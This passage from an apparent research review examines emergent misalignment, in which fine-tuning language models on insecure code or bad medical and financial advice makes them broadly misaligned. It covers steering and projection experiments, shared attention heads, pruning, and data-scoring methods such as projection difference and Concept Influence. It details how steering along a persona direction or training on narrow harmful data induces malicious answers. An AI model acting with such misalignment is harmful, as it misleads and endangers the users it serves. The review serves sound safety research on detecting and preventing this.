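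This failure is hard to interpret because both columns of the table depend on the same judge's alignment score, so anything that makes all answers more aligned lowers both. The projection may have removed a general disposition to be reckless, which includes giving reckless financial advice. It may instead have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, or prevented it from learning much from the harmful examples. Asking the blocked model to play a villain would help distinguish these possibilities, but Nadaf didn't run that test.

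The random subspace is also a weak control, because it contains far less of the model's activity than the persona subspace does. A style subspace would be a stronger one. Nadaf measured how much the subspaces from medicine, finance, sports and code overlap with each other, on a scale where 1 means that they coincide. The average was 0.513 for persona, 0.801 for style and 0.455 for topic, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Being shared across subjects is therefore not specific to persona directions, since the difference between formal and casual writing is shared even more widely. Most of the persona core lies outside the style core, but none of Nadaf's runs blocked the style core during harmful training. If blocking it also prevented misalignment, the result would be little evidence about personas in particular.

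Nadaf ruled out the possibility that the projection worked by disrupting the assistant in general. The persona subspace overlaps with the direction for the default assistant (average cosine 0.565), so Nadaf first removed that direction from the subspace and projected out only what remained. The misalignment rate was still 0.0%.

The subspace comes from an instruction-tuned model, which leaves open whether it formed in pretraining or in post-training.

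One of Nadaf's results fits poorly with recruitment. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on Betley's insecure code and, separately, on the educational version, in which the user asks for flawed code for a good reason. On the eight questions, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational code. If the model were inferring the author's character from the examples, the educational version should have led to fewer misaligned answers. Nadaf found the expected difference in a measure of the first training step, but not in the finished models' answers.

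Nadaf also tested whether a fixed amount of bad data does more harm when it covers more subjects. Recruitment predicts this, because an author who gives bad advice about everything is more likely to be malicious than one who is only bad at finance. Training on four subjects together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than adding up four separately trained sets of weight changes did, about a tenth of the total rise. This is weak evidence for recruitment, because the difference changed sign when Nadaf also counted the change in aligned answers, and the judge's ratings showed no reliable difference between four subjects and one.

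### Adding the direction to an untouched model

In the reverse experiment, Nadaf steered the original instruct model with the leading direction of the subspace at the same three layers. On the same 83 questions, the misalignment rate rose with the strength of steering:

| Steering strength, as a fraction of a typical activation | Persona direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
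| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% |

At the highest strength in the table, the steered model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one, and 98% of its answers were coherent. Steering changed no weights, so the original model could already produce broadly misaligned behaviour. This counts against the view that fine-tuning has to build that behaviour. It also counts against erosion and collapse as necessary causes, because the model's safety training and its representations of other characters were intact. The result shows that the direction is sufficient for misalignment, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning uses the direction, because steering can push activations further than fine-tuning would.

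Projecting the subspace out of a model that had already become misaligned was less effective than blocking it during training. The misalignment rate fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, while removing a random subspace instead gave 28.2%. So the subspace seems essential for misalignment to form, but seems to account for only about a third of it afterwards. The finished model may produce the behaviour in other ways, or later layers may restore some of what the projection removes at layers 18, 24 and 30.

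Nadaf also tried to keep the weight changes, instead of the activations, from using the subspace. The columns of LoRA's matrix *B* determine which directions its addition to the weights can write to. For the matrices that write to the residual stream, Nadaf removed the persona component from every update to *B*:

∇*B* ← (*I* − *UU*ᵀ)∇*B*,

where the columns of *U* span the persona subspace. This had almost no effect, with a misalignment rate of 26.6% compared with 26.7% in a matching run without the filter. When Nadaf instead allowed only updates along the subspace, the rate was 11.5%.

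The original weights may explain this result. Suppose a frozen matrix already adds 2 units along the persona direction for every unit of some input. If fine-tuning an earlier layer raises that input from 1 to 3, the activation along the persona direction rises from 2 to 6, even though no new weight points along it. Fine-tuning would then be amplifying an existing mechanism, consistent with the recruitment hypothesis. Nadaf interprets the result similarly, but didn't trace which weights carry the change. These runs also trained only two kinds of matrix, while the activation experiment trained seven.

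### Moving a direction between models

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, which made it misaligned. They then computed a direction by subtracting the model's average activation on its aligned answers from the average on its misaligned ones. Since this direction comes from the fine-tuned model, they needed separate evidence that it existed before fine-tuning.

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the base model's activations distinguish misaligned answers from aligned ones. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen misaligned answer scores higher than a randomly chosen aligned one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The base model's AUC was about 0.89, ranging from 0.84 to 0.93 across four training runs. This shows that the distinction can be read from the activations before post-training, though hostile vocabulary could account for some of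 it. They don't claim that the distinction comes from human text, because recent pretraining data may contain writing by aligned models.

Next they transplanted directions between models that share only their pretraining. They took a direction from a fine-tune of the instruct model and added it to the base model. They also took one from a fine-tune of the base model and added it to an instruct model trained on secure code. On Betley's eight questions, with a local Qwen model as judge, 2.8% of all answers were misaligned with the transplanted directions, compared with about 1.1% with random directions. On 20 questions that hadn't been used to find the direction, the base model gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time with the transplanted direction, 3.4% with a random direction and 3.8% with no steering.

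The recipient models had no harmful fine-tuning, so they must already have been able to respond to the direction. That counts against the by-product explanation, but the effect is small. The average also leaves out a fourth run because its source model gave too few misaligned answers to compute a direction.

Drake and Eberstadt then built a second vector with Chen's persona-vector method in the original instruct model, without any data from misaligned models. This vector certainly existed before fine-tuning. It has a cosine of 0.35 to 0.55 with the directions from fine-tuned models, and the two kinds of direction behaved quite differently:

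| Test | Direction from a fine-tuned model | Persona vector from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers when added to the original instruct model | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Misaligned answers left after removal from a model trained on bad medical advice | 10.1% | 27.3% |
| Concentration of LoRA's weight changes along it (chance is 1) | 3.7 | 1.0 to 1.5 |

The direction in the first column of the second row comes from the medical model itself, and the model gave misaligned answers about 21% of the time before any direction was removed. The third row is for the instruct model trained on insecure code.

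The persona vector steers the original model, but removing it didn't make the medical model less misaligned, and the weight changes from insecure code don't concentrate along it. The directions from fine-tuned models pass these last two tests, but the one from insecure code doesn't steer the instruct model that the fine-tuning started from. If fine-tuning had only strengthened an existing direction, we would expect a single direction to pass all three tests. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the fine-tuned direction contains components that don't correspond to misalignment in the original model. Fine-tuning may therefore use part of an existing representation and add something new, so the by-product explanation could still be partly right.

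However, the removal test is a weak test of the persona vector's role. The 27.3% figure comes from removing the vector at the last layer, where the projection acts directly on the output, and removing it at every layer made the answers incoherent. Blocking Nadaf's subspace, which also came from a model before harmful fine-tuning, did prevent misalignment, but that subspace had four dimensions per layer and Nadaf blocked it during training.

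### Testing the erosion explanation

Drake and Eberstadt tested for erosion by measuring how fine-tuning moved activations along two directions. The first was the difference between the instruct and base models, which captures everything that post-training changed. The second was the misalignment direction from the insecure-code fine-tunes.

All four fine-tunes of the instruct model (LoRA and full fine-tuning, each on secure and insecure code) moved back towards the base model by similar amounts, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80. Erosion in this general sense therefore occurred even in the models that stayed aligned. Only LoRA on insecure code moved towards the misalignment direction, with a cosine of +0.11, compared with about zero for LoRA on secure code.

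Post-training changes much more than safety, so the researchers also measured movement along a refusal direction. Training on secure code moved the instruct model further against this direction than training on insecure code did. This is also evidence against erosion, though other safety mechanisms might have weakened without changing the model's position along it.

The best evidence against erosion comes from the base model, which had no safety training to lose. After LoRA fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 28.5% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.4% after good advice. The instruct model's rate after bad advice was 25.1%. Erosion therefore can't be the main cause here, though it may make misalignment easier in some models.

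### LoRA, full fine-tuning and distance

Whether fine-tuning uses the misalignment direction also depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned an instruct model on insecure code and found that 3.4% of its answers were misaligned after LoRA at rank 32, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. For the base model, the rates were 1.8% and 0.1%. These figures combine four training runs of each kind, and one of the four LoRA runs on the instruct model didn't produce misalignment either.

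Within LoRA, smaller, lower-rank updates caused more misalignment. At ranks 1, 8, 32 and 64, the share of misaligned answers was 10.4%, 7.4%, 5.1% and 1.3%. Activations also moved less towards the misalignment direction as the rank rose, and full fine-tuning moved them away from it. The ordering was the same when the researchers measured activations on ordinary answers from the original model, but on that text even LoRA moved the instruct model's activations slightly away from the direction. The higher-rank models also fitted the training data better, so rank wasn't the only difference between them. In 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

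Full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent misalignment. The same 32-billion-parameter model gave about 22% misaligned answers after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt explain this with two variables: capacity, which is roughly how freely the training method can change the model, and distance, which is how far the solution to the training task lies from broad misalignment in the model's representations.

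On this account, insecure code is distant from broad misalignment, because writing a program with a security flaw has little in common with wanting to harm people. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build a separate mechanism for flawed code, but low-rank LoRA doesn't, so it uses the existing misalignment direction, which helps somewhat in producing such code. Bad medical advice is close to broad misalignment, so learning to give it makes the model broadly misaligned with either method.

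The researchers also ruled out some simpler explanations. If explicit harm in the data were what mattered, more explicit datasets should cause more misalignment after full fine-tuning, but they don't:

| Dataset | Rated explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
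| Extreme sports | 66.1 | 6.4% |

Misalignment stayed below 1% at every checkpoint of the full fine-tune on insecure code, so the model didn't become misaligned early and then recover. Large weight changes don't explain the low rate either. Penalising them never raised misalignment above about 1%, even when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model learning to write insecure code.

Distance is the weak part of the account. Drake and Eberstadt could barely distinguish medical advice from code with a direct geometric measure, and they rely more on a loss-based probe of whether the direction helps the model fit the data. GPT-4o does become misaligned when trained on insecure code, apparently with full fine-tuning, and they suggest that code may be closer to misalignment in that model. But nobody outside OpenAI can measure this distance, and an account that infers distance from the outcome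 can explain any outcome. The account correctly predicted that LoRA fine-tuning on bad medical advice would cause misalignment, but most other theories would predict that too.

The effect of rank isn't clear evidence that fine-tuning uses an existing direction rather than changing behaviour as a by-product. When fine-tuning has fewer weights to adjust, each change might have more side effects, whether or not a direction existed beforehand.

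### Projecting out versus steering away

Drake and Eberstadt also projected out their misalignment direction while training on insecure code with LoRA. This reduced the share of misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. About 66% of the misalignment therefore passed through the direction (1 − 1.6/4.75). Unlike Nadaf's blocked model, this one learned the narrow task about as well as its random control, writing insecure code 8.0% of the time compared with the control's 10.4%. However, the direction came from a model that was already misaligned. Nadaf avoided that problem, but the blocked model lost the narrow task, so neither experiment fully demonstrates recruitment.

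A different intervention made misalignment worse. While fully fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed multiple of the direction from the activations, and stopped subtracting it before testing. The figures are averages over three training runs on the eight questions:

| Model | No steering | Steered away from the direction | Steered with a random direction |
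|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The last entry for Qwen2.5-7B is the range over the three runs.

For example, suppose the model fits the bad medical answers best when its activations score 3 along the direction. If steering subtracts 5 during training, the weights must add 8 to reach that score, so the model scores 8 once the steering stops. By contrast, projecting out erases whatever the weights write along the direction, so writing more doesn't improve the fit. Steering towards the direction would lower the final score. If steering adds 5 during training, the weights only need to contribute −2, and the model scores −2 once the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt report that Chen's team used this kind of steering to stop models acquiring unwanted traits.

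The increase in misalignment is evidence that learning from bad medical advice involves this direction, since random directions had no such effect. Steering towards the direction during full fine-tuning on code produced no extra misalignment, but this result is less clear. The researchers conclude that pushing activations along a direction isn't enough to install the behaviour. By the calculation above, though, steering towards the direction would tend to prevent misalignment anyway.

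### Convergence across datasets

If harmful fine-tunes use an existing direction, different datasets should lead to the same one. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported evidence of this in 2025. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Soligo's team took a misalignment direction from one LoRA fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and used it to steer the original model. The team also removed the direction from two fine-tunes trained on other data, which reduced misalignment in those models.

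Nadaf compared how the medical, financial and sports fine-tunes changed the same model's activations. After subtracting the movement common to any such change, the similarity between them was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes of the same kind. This similarity is hard to explain if each dataset has its own accidental side effects. But all three datasets consist of short advice in the same conversational format, which probably explains some of the similarity, because Li and colleagues found that rewriting medical advice as code changed the misalignment direction considerably.

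Drake and Eberstadt found much less agreement when they used a stricter measure. Before computing the cosine, they whitened the activations, which means rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. Otherwise, the uneven spread of activations can make unrelated vectors look alike.

For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because they have the same large first coordinate. If activations typically vary by 10 along that coordinate and by 1 along the second, dividing by these amounts gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

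Whitening reduced the cosine between the financial-advice and extreme-sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. After whitening, the highest cosine between the directions for any two datasets was 0.27, for code and medical advice, while repeated training on code gave values between 0.75 and 0.84. Removing the code direction from the medical model also didn't reduce its misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that each dataset uses a largely separate direction within a partly shared subspace. Fine-tuning could still be recruiting existing directions in that case, but a developer who blocked or monitored one direction could miss a dataset that uses another.

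### Why the broad solution may be easier to learn

According to Drake and Eberstadt, Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that fine-tuning favours broad misalignment over misalignment limited to the training topic because the broad solution is more stable and lowers the training loss more.

A model trained on reckless answers about money can fit the data by becoming reckless about everything. This is simpler than being reckless only about money, which also requires detecting whether a question is about money. The loss doesn't penalise the simpler solution, because all the training examples are about money.

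This helps explain why misalignment spreads, but it doesn't show that the model had a general direction for recklessness beforehand. Fine-tuning could easily find a direction that already affects every topic, which fits recruitment. But a newly built mechanism that works the same way on every topic would also be simpler than one that depends on the topic, so the same argument fits the by-product explanation.

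### Shared attention heads

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looks for common components instead of common directions. It focuses on attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on medical, financial and sports advice. They then copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the misalignment direction at layer 23.

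They ranked 368 heads in this way for each fine-tune. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If each top five were a random draw, the expected number of heads in common would be

368 × (5/368)³ ≈ 0.0009.

All the top heads were in layers 17 to 22, so this comparison may be too generous. But even with only the 96 heads in those layers, the expected number would be about 0.014.

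The researchers then replaced the outputs of each fine-tune's top five heads with those of the original model while it wrote answers. Each rate is the share of 144 answers to nine questions that a DeepSeek model judged misaligned and coherent:

| Fine-tune | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
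| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers, and each figure for them is an average over ten sets. The researchers also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between fine-tunes. The swapped outputs had between 59% and 119% of the original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

The fine-tunes therefore rely on some of the same components, and these are partly interchangeable. Like the shared directions, this is evidence against a separate side effect for each dataset. The overlap could still be a common side effect, since all three fine-tunes start from the same weights and train on similar conversations. The study didn't rank the heads of a model trained on good advice. If the same three heads ranked highest in that model, they would be the ones this kind of fine-tuning tends to change, whatever the content.

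### Shared weights found by pruning

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested whether misalignment depends on particular weights that exist before fine-tuning. They collected a fine-tuned model's answers within its narrow topic and scored each weight *w* by

*I* = *w* · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *L* is the loss on those answers. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by about −*I*. If a weight is 0.2 and its gradient is −3, its score is −0.6, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.6. A strongly negative score therefore marks a weight that helps the model to produce the answers.

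For the medical, financial and sports datasets, the researchers took the weights with the most negative scores, left out those that also matter for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero before harmful fine-tuning. This pruning reduced broad misalignment in every case, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. In most cases, pruning weights found with one dataset also reduced misalignment from another. Pruning random weights had no such effect.

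This result separates broad misalignment from the narrow task, which Nadaf's experiment did not do. It suggests that the spread of misalignment depends on a small set of weights that already do something in the original model, which fits recruitment better than a by-product. However, the researchers needed a harmful fine-tune to find these weights, and they didn't test whether the weights act through a persona direction.

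The study also provides evidence against one version of erosion, in which emergent misalignment is simply a model's existing ability to comply with harmful requests, exposed when safety training is weakened. Orgad and colleagues used the same method to find the weights that let a model comply with such requests once its refusals fail. If this version were right, pruning those weights should reduce emergent misalignment, but it didn't.

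### Villains and collapsed personas

In the simplest form of the recruitment hypothesis, the fine-tuned assistant has become a villain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* tests this with a morality questionnaire, in which models rate 30 statements about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity from 0 to 5.

The researchers first asked the original GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B to answer as eight villains, including a cult lieutenant and a vengeful prison guard. The villains gave low ratings to care and fairness, and often gave high ratings to loyalty, authority or purity. The models fine-tuned on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated care and fairness highly and rated the other values higher than before fine-tuning. None of the villains' ratings matched this pattern.

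The difference is hard to explain by supposing that the model occasionally answers as a villain. Suppose the ordinary assistant rates care at 4.5 and authority at 2.5, and a villain rates them at 0.5 and 5. The model would have to answer as the villain 80% of the time to raise its average rating of authority to 4.5, and its average rating of care would then fall to 1.3. These numbers are invented, but no mixture of the two characters would give high average ratings to both care and authority.

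The researchers propose that harmful training damages the model's ability to represent distinct characters. To test this, they had four families of models answer the questionnaire as 100 ordinary personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Across the four families, the stability of repeated answers fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning in general.

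They also measured how many directions the differences between personas occupy in Qwen3's activations. If *λ*₁, *λ*₂, … are the variances along the principal components, the measure is

(Σ*λ*ᵢ)² / Σ*λ*ᵢ².

Four equal variances give 4, while variances of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 16/6 ≈ 2.7. Moving every persona by the same amount towards malice would not change this number. At the final layer, the number was 10.5% lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than in the original model. This drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the drop after fine-tuning on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the two drops differed by only about half a percentage point.

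These results are evidence against the simplest form of recruitment, in which the assistant switches to a villain. They don't rule out recruitment in general, and the researchers accept that the assistant could shift towards a darker character while its representations of other characters deteriorate. The eight villains were also all openly cruel, whereas a deceptive character might claim to value care and fairness, and a sarcastic one might give extreme ratings to everything.

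Nadaf's steering experiment produced misalignment without changing any weights, so collapse is unlikely to be the sole cause. Giving the steered model the same questionnaire would test whether the existing direction also produces the unusual profile, in which every value is rated highly. If the model instead answered like a villain, fine-tuning must be doing more than strengthening that direction.

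## Scoring training data before fine-tuning

If harmful fine-tuning works partly through directions that a model already has, a developer can check a dataset against those directions before training on it. Researchers have proposed several scores for this. Each score should be higher for data that is more likely to cause a particular trait or behaviour the developer wants to avoid.

A developer could use such a score to rank the examples within one dataset and remove the worst, or to rank whole datasets and decide which are safe to train on. A score that works for one task may not work for the other. For example, a score that finds the bad answers in a set of medical advice may be useless for comparing medical advice with code.

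### Projection difference

Chen's team introduced projection difference along with persona vectors, and Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, restate the formula and test it. The original model first writes its own answer *y*′ᵢ to each training prompt *x*ᵢ. The researcher then records the average activation *a* over the training answer *y*ᵢ and over the model's own answer, and compares the two along a persona vector *v*:

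projection difference = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*a*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *a*(*x*ᵢ, *y*′ᵢ)] · *v*.

A positive value means that the training answers lie further along the direction than what the model would have written, so training should push the model that way. The table below applies the formula to three invented training pairs, using the direction (0.8, 0.6) from the earlier two-number example:

| Prompt | Training answer | Model's own answer | Difference |
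|---|---|---|---|
| How should I treat a fever? | (5, 4), scores 6.4 | (1, 1), scores 1.4 | 5.0 |
| How should I invest my savings? | (4, 3), scores 5.0 | (3, 1), scores 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Write a villain's speech for my play | (6, 5), scores 7.8 | (7, 4), scores 8.0 | −0.2 |

The projection difference is (5.0 + 2.0 − 0.2)/3 ≈ 2.3.

The villain's speech shows why the formula includes the model's own answers as a baseline. Its training answer has the highest score of the three, but the model would already write a speech that scores slightly higher, so this example doesn't push it towards evil. Without the baseline, the speech would look like the most dangerous example, and a collection of harmless plays could score above a set of bad medical advice.

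Kowal and colleagues also test the version without a baseline, which they call Vector Filter. It averages *a*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) · *v* and skips the slowest step, generating the baseline answers. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter and 142 seconds with projection difference. At the same rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours and 39 hours, respectively.

Subtracting the model's own answers as a baseline seems to help most when the model already shows the trait. Qwen2.5-7B was somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning, and in two of four datasets, projection difference was the best of four methods at finding the examples that made it more so. Kowal's team suggests that the subtraction separated examples that would increase sycophancy from those that only matched the model's existing level.

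### Concept Influence

Projection difference is a simplified form of an older and more expensive calculation. An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. If *φ* measures the behaviour, *θ* stands for the weights and *L*(*z*) is the loss on example *z*, then

influence(*z*) = −∇*φ*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*),

where both gradients are with respect to *θ*, and *H* is the curvature of the training loss. Suppose the model had a single weight, with ∇*L*(*z*) = −2 and *H* = 4. Giving the example more weight would then shift the trained weight by 2/4 = 0.5 per unit. If ∇*φ* = 3, the behaviour would rise by 1.5.

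Researchers usually set *φ* to the loss on one test answer. Kowal and colleagues point out that this choice tends to find training examples that share the test answer's words rather than its attitude. In one case, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The standard method traced the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

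Concept Influence replaces the loss on the test answer with the answer's score along a chosen direction *v*, *φ* = *h* · *v*. The direction can be a persona vector or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. For the revenge question, this method traced the answer to data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal's team then derives projection difference from Concept Influence by a series of approximations:

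1. Ignore curvature by replacing *H* with the identity matrix. This leaves only the two gradients.
2. Write both gradients in terms of activations at the layer where *v* lies. Let *J*_test and *J*_train describe how the activations on the test and training texts respond to the weights, and let *g* be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. The influence becomes −*v*ᵀ(*J*_test *J*_trainᵀ)*g*.
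3. Replace the matrix *J*_test *J*_trainᵀ with the identity as well, which leaves −*v* · *g*.
4. Replace −*g*, the change in activation that would lower the loss fastest, with the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the model's own answer.

The last replacement would be exact if the loss were half the squared distance between those two activations. A language model's loss is different, so Kowal and colleagues claim only an approximate relation.

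Replacing the matrix *J*_test *J*_trainᵀ with the identity matters more for emergent misalignment. The matrix describes how a weight change that moves the activation on a training example would move the activation on an unrelated test question. With the identity in its place, the whole effect is assumed to carry over, so projection difference can't distinguish data whose effect will stay within its topic from data whose effect will spread.

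Concept Influence keeps this information but takes about eight times as long as projection difference. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, not including the time to compute the curvature. The team also took its test answers from the fine-tuned model, choosing those that a judge rated highest for the trait. Used this way, the method explains the effects of a fine-tune that has already been done. Projection difference and Vector Filter need only the original model, so they can warn of problems before fine-tuning.

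### Removing the highest-scoring examples

Kowal and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets: extreme political opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong answers to school maths problems. Half of the examples in each dataset were harmless. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on them with LoRA, ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, and retrained the models. A judge then rated the retrained models for evil and sycophancy from 0 to 100.

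Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait, and training on those examples alone increased it. Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full insecure-code mixture and about 10 after training on only the most influential examples. Some models trained on the top 10% to 20% of a dataset became much more evil than the model trained on all of it, though some increase was likely, because half of each full dataset was harmless.

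For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. The two projection methods did better than standard influence functions on the opinions and medical advice datasets, where the training answers resemble the behaviour the judge scores. In Llama, all the methods that use a persona vector did better than standard influence functions.

The projection methods did worst on maths. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference did better but was less reliable than the gradient-based methods. Wrong answers to maths problems contain no malice, so a direction for evil presumably does little to distinguish them from correct ones. This is a serious failure because data with no visible malice can produce a malicious model, which is what makes emergent misalignment puzzling. Kowal and colleagues recommend gradient-based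 methods when the training data and the test questions differ widely.

These experiments test whether the scores can rank examples within a dataset. Every mixture had the same share of bad examples, so the experiments don't show whether a dataset's average score predicts how misaligned the fine-tuned model will be.

A result from Drake and Eberstadt gives some reason for doubt. In the original Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they averaged the activations on 500 answers from the risky financial data and subtracted the average on the model's own answers to the same prompts. Projection difference is the projection of this vector onto *v*. They did the same for extreme sports, but for medicine they subtracted the average on good advice from the average on bad advice.

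After whitening, the directions had cosines of only −0.05 to 0.14 with the misalignment direction from the insecure-code fine-tune. When the researchers added each direction to the base model, about 2% of answers to Betley's eight questions were misaligned, compared with about 1% for random directions, and no difference passed the significance threshold they had set in advance. On 20 other questions there was practically no difference.

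Yet full fine-tuning on the same three datasets made between 6% and 22% of answers misaligned, so the training answers must differ from the model's own mostly in style, length, subject matter and other properties unrelated to misalignment. A small component of that difference along the persona vector might still rank datasets correctly. But persona vectors also pick up some style, so a dataset could get a high score just because its answers are written differently from the model's.

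### Filtering ordinary post-training data

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant Conversations, which volunteers wrote and of which about 2% to 3% is toxic. Fine-tuning the base model Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on a test of conversation and instruction-following from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3.

The team ranked the conversations with each method and trained new models on only those ranked safest. Vector Filter, the method that needs the least compute, worked best. A model trained on the 5% it ranked safest scored 67 on the conversation test, matching a model trained on the full dataset, and had an evil score of only 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than standard influence functions when the team kept very little data, but better when they kept more than 10%.

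Vector Filter probably did well here because the harmful text is openly toxic. In that case, the direction for evil matches what the developer wants to remove, and the model's own answers matter less as a baseline. Some of the improvement may also come from training on less data, which leaves the model closer to its starting point. Comparing against a random 5% of the conversations would show how much. The evil scores are low throughout, so the improvement is 1.5 points on a scale of 100.

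### Feature proximity

In 2026, Gouki Minegishi and colleagues studied feature proximity, or how close the features of the training data lie to features for toxic content. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Minegishi's team found that feature proximity predicts whether emergent misalignment appears.

Proximity could matter because a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. If training strengthens a feature for overconfident advice by 5 units, and that feature's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with a toxic feature's direction, the activation also rises by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 units along the toxic direction, even if nothing in the data is toxic. With a cosine of 0.05, the rise would be only 0.25 units.

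Drake and Eberstadt object that proximity treats the spread of misalignment as a property of the data alone. In their experiments, training Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code made it misaligned when they used LoRA, but hardly at all when they used full fine-tuning. A score that depends only on the data and the original model must give the same prediction for both methods. Projection difference has the same limitation.

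Li and colleagues also use distance, but they predict which test questions will get malicious answers rather than which datasets are dangerous. They take the cosine similarity between the original model's activation on each question and its average activation over the training prompts. They don't have to name a trait to use this measure. It can indicate where fine-tuning will have the strongest effects, but not whether they will be harmful.

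### Steered loss

Wang and colleagues asked whether activating a persona feature makes the training data easier to predict. They steered the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, #10, and measured the change in its loss on each fine-tuning dataset *D*:

Δ(*D*) = *L*(*D*, with steering) − *L*(*D*, without steering).

A negative value means a more toxic model would predict the data better, so fine-tuning can lower the loss simply by strengthening the feature.

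For example, suppose a bad medical answer has 100 tokens, ten of which carry the harmful advice. Steering raises the probability of each harmful token from 0.05 to 0.15, which lowers the loss by 10 × ln 3 ≈ 11.0. It also disturbs the model slightly, so the probability of each of the other 90 tokens falls from 0.80 to 0.75, which raises the loss by about 5.8. Overall, the loss falls by about 5.2. For a good answer with 100 ordinary tokens, steering would raise the loss by about 6.5.

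Steering with #10 lowered the loss on every dataset of wrong advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. The team then used the change in loss to predict whether the advice was correct. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.82 for individual prompts and 0.91 for averages over 6,000 prompts.

These figures should be compared with random guessing, which on this measure scores about the share of positive cases. Wang's team made two sets of wrong answers and one set of correct answers in each of eight fields. If the test included all of them and counted wrong advice as positive, guessing would score about 0.67. The test also covered only whether the advice was wrong, not how misaligned the resulting model would be. All the wrong-advice datasets made GPT-4o misaligned to a similar degree, so they couldn't be used to check whether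 the score correctly ranks datasets by how much misalignment they cause.

Once the feature is known, the method takes little compute. It requires two passes over the data, one with steering and one without, and doesn't involve computing gradients or generating new answers. The loss without steering is the baseline. But Wang's team found feature #10 by comparing GPT-4o with misaligned fine-tunes, including ones trained on some of the same datasets, so new kinds of harmful data would be a fairer test.

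### The slope of the loss along a persona direction

Drake and Eberstadt measure how quickly the loss changes as steering begins:

slope = d*L*(*D*, *h* + *cv*)/d*c* at *c* = 0.

For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before fine-tuning, *v* was the misalignment direction from the insecure-code fine-tune. The slope on insecure code was −0.52 for this direction and about zero for a random one. Steering the model towards misalignment therefore makes insecure code easier for it to predict.

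But training on secure code doesn't make the model misaligned, and the slope on secure code was still −0.37, about 71% of the value for insecure code. Any threshold that catches insecure code with a comfortable margin would also flag secure code. Some of the slope probably comes from something the two datasets share, such as the plain style of the code. A developer would have to compare each dataset with a harmless one of the same kind instead of relying on a fixed threshold.

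The researchers also used the slope to compare four inducers, and its size put them in the right order:

| Dataset | Size of the slope | Misaligned answers after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

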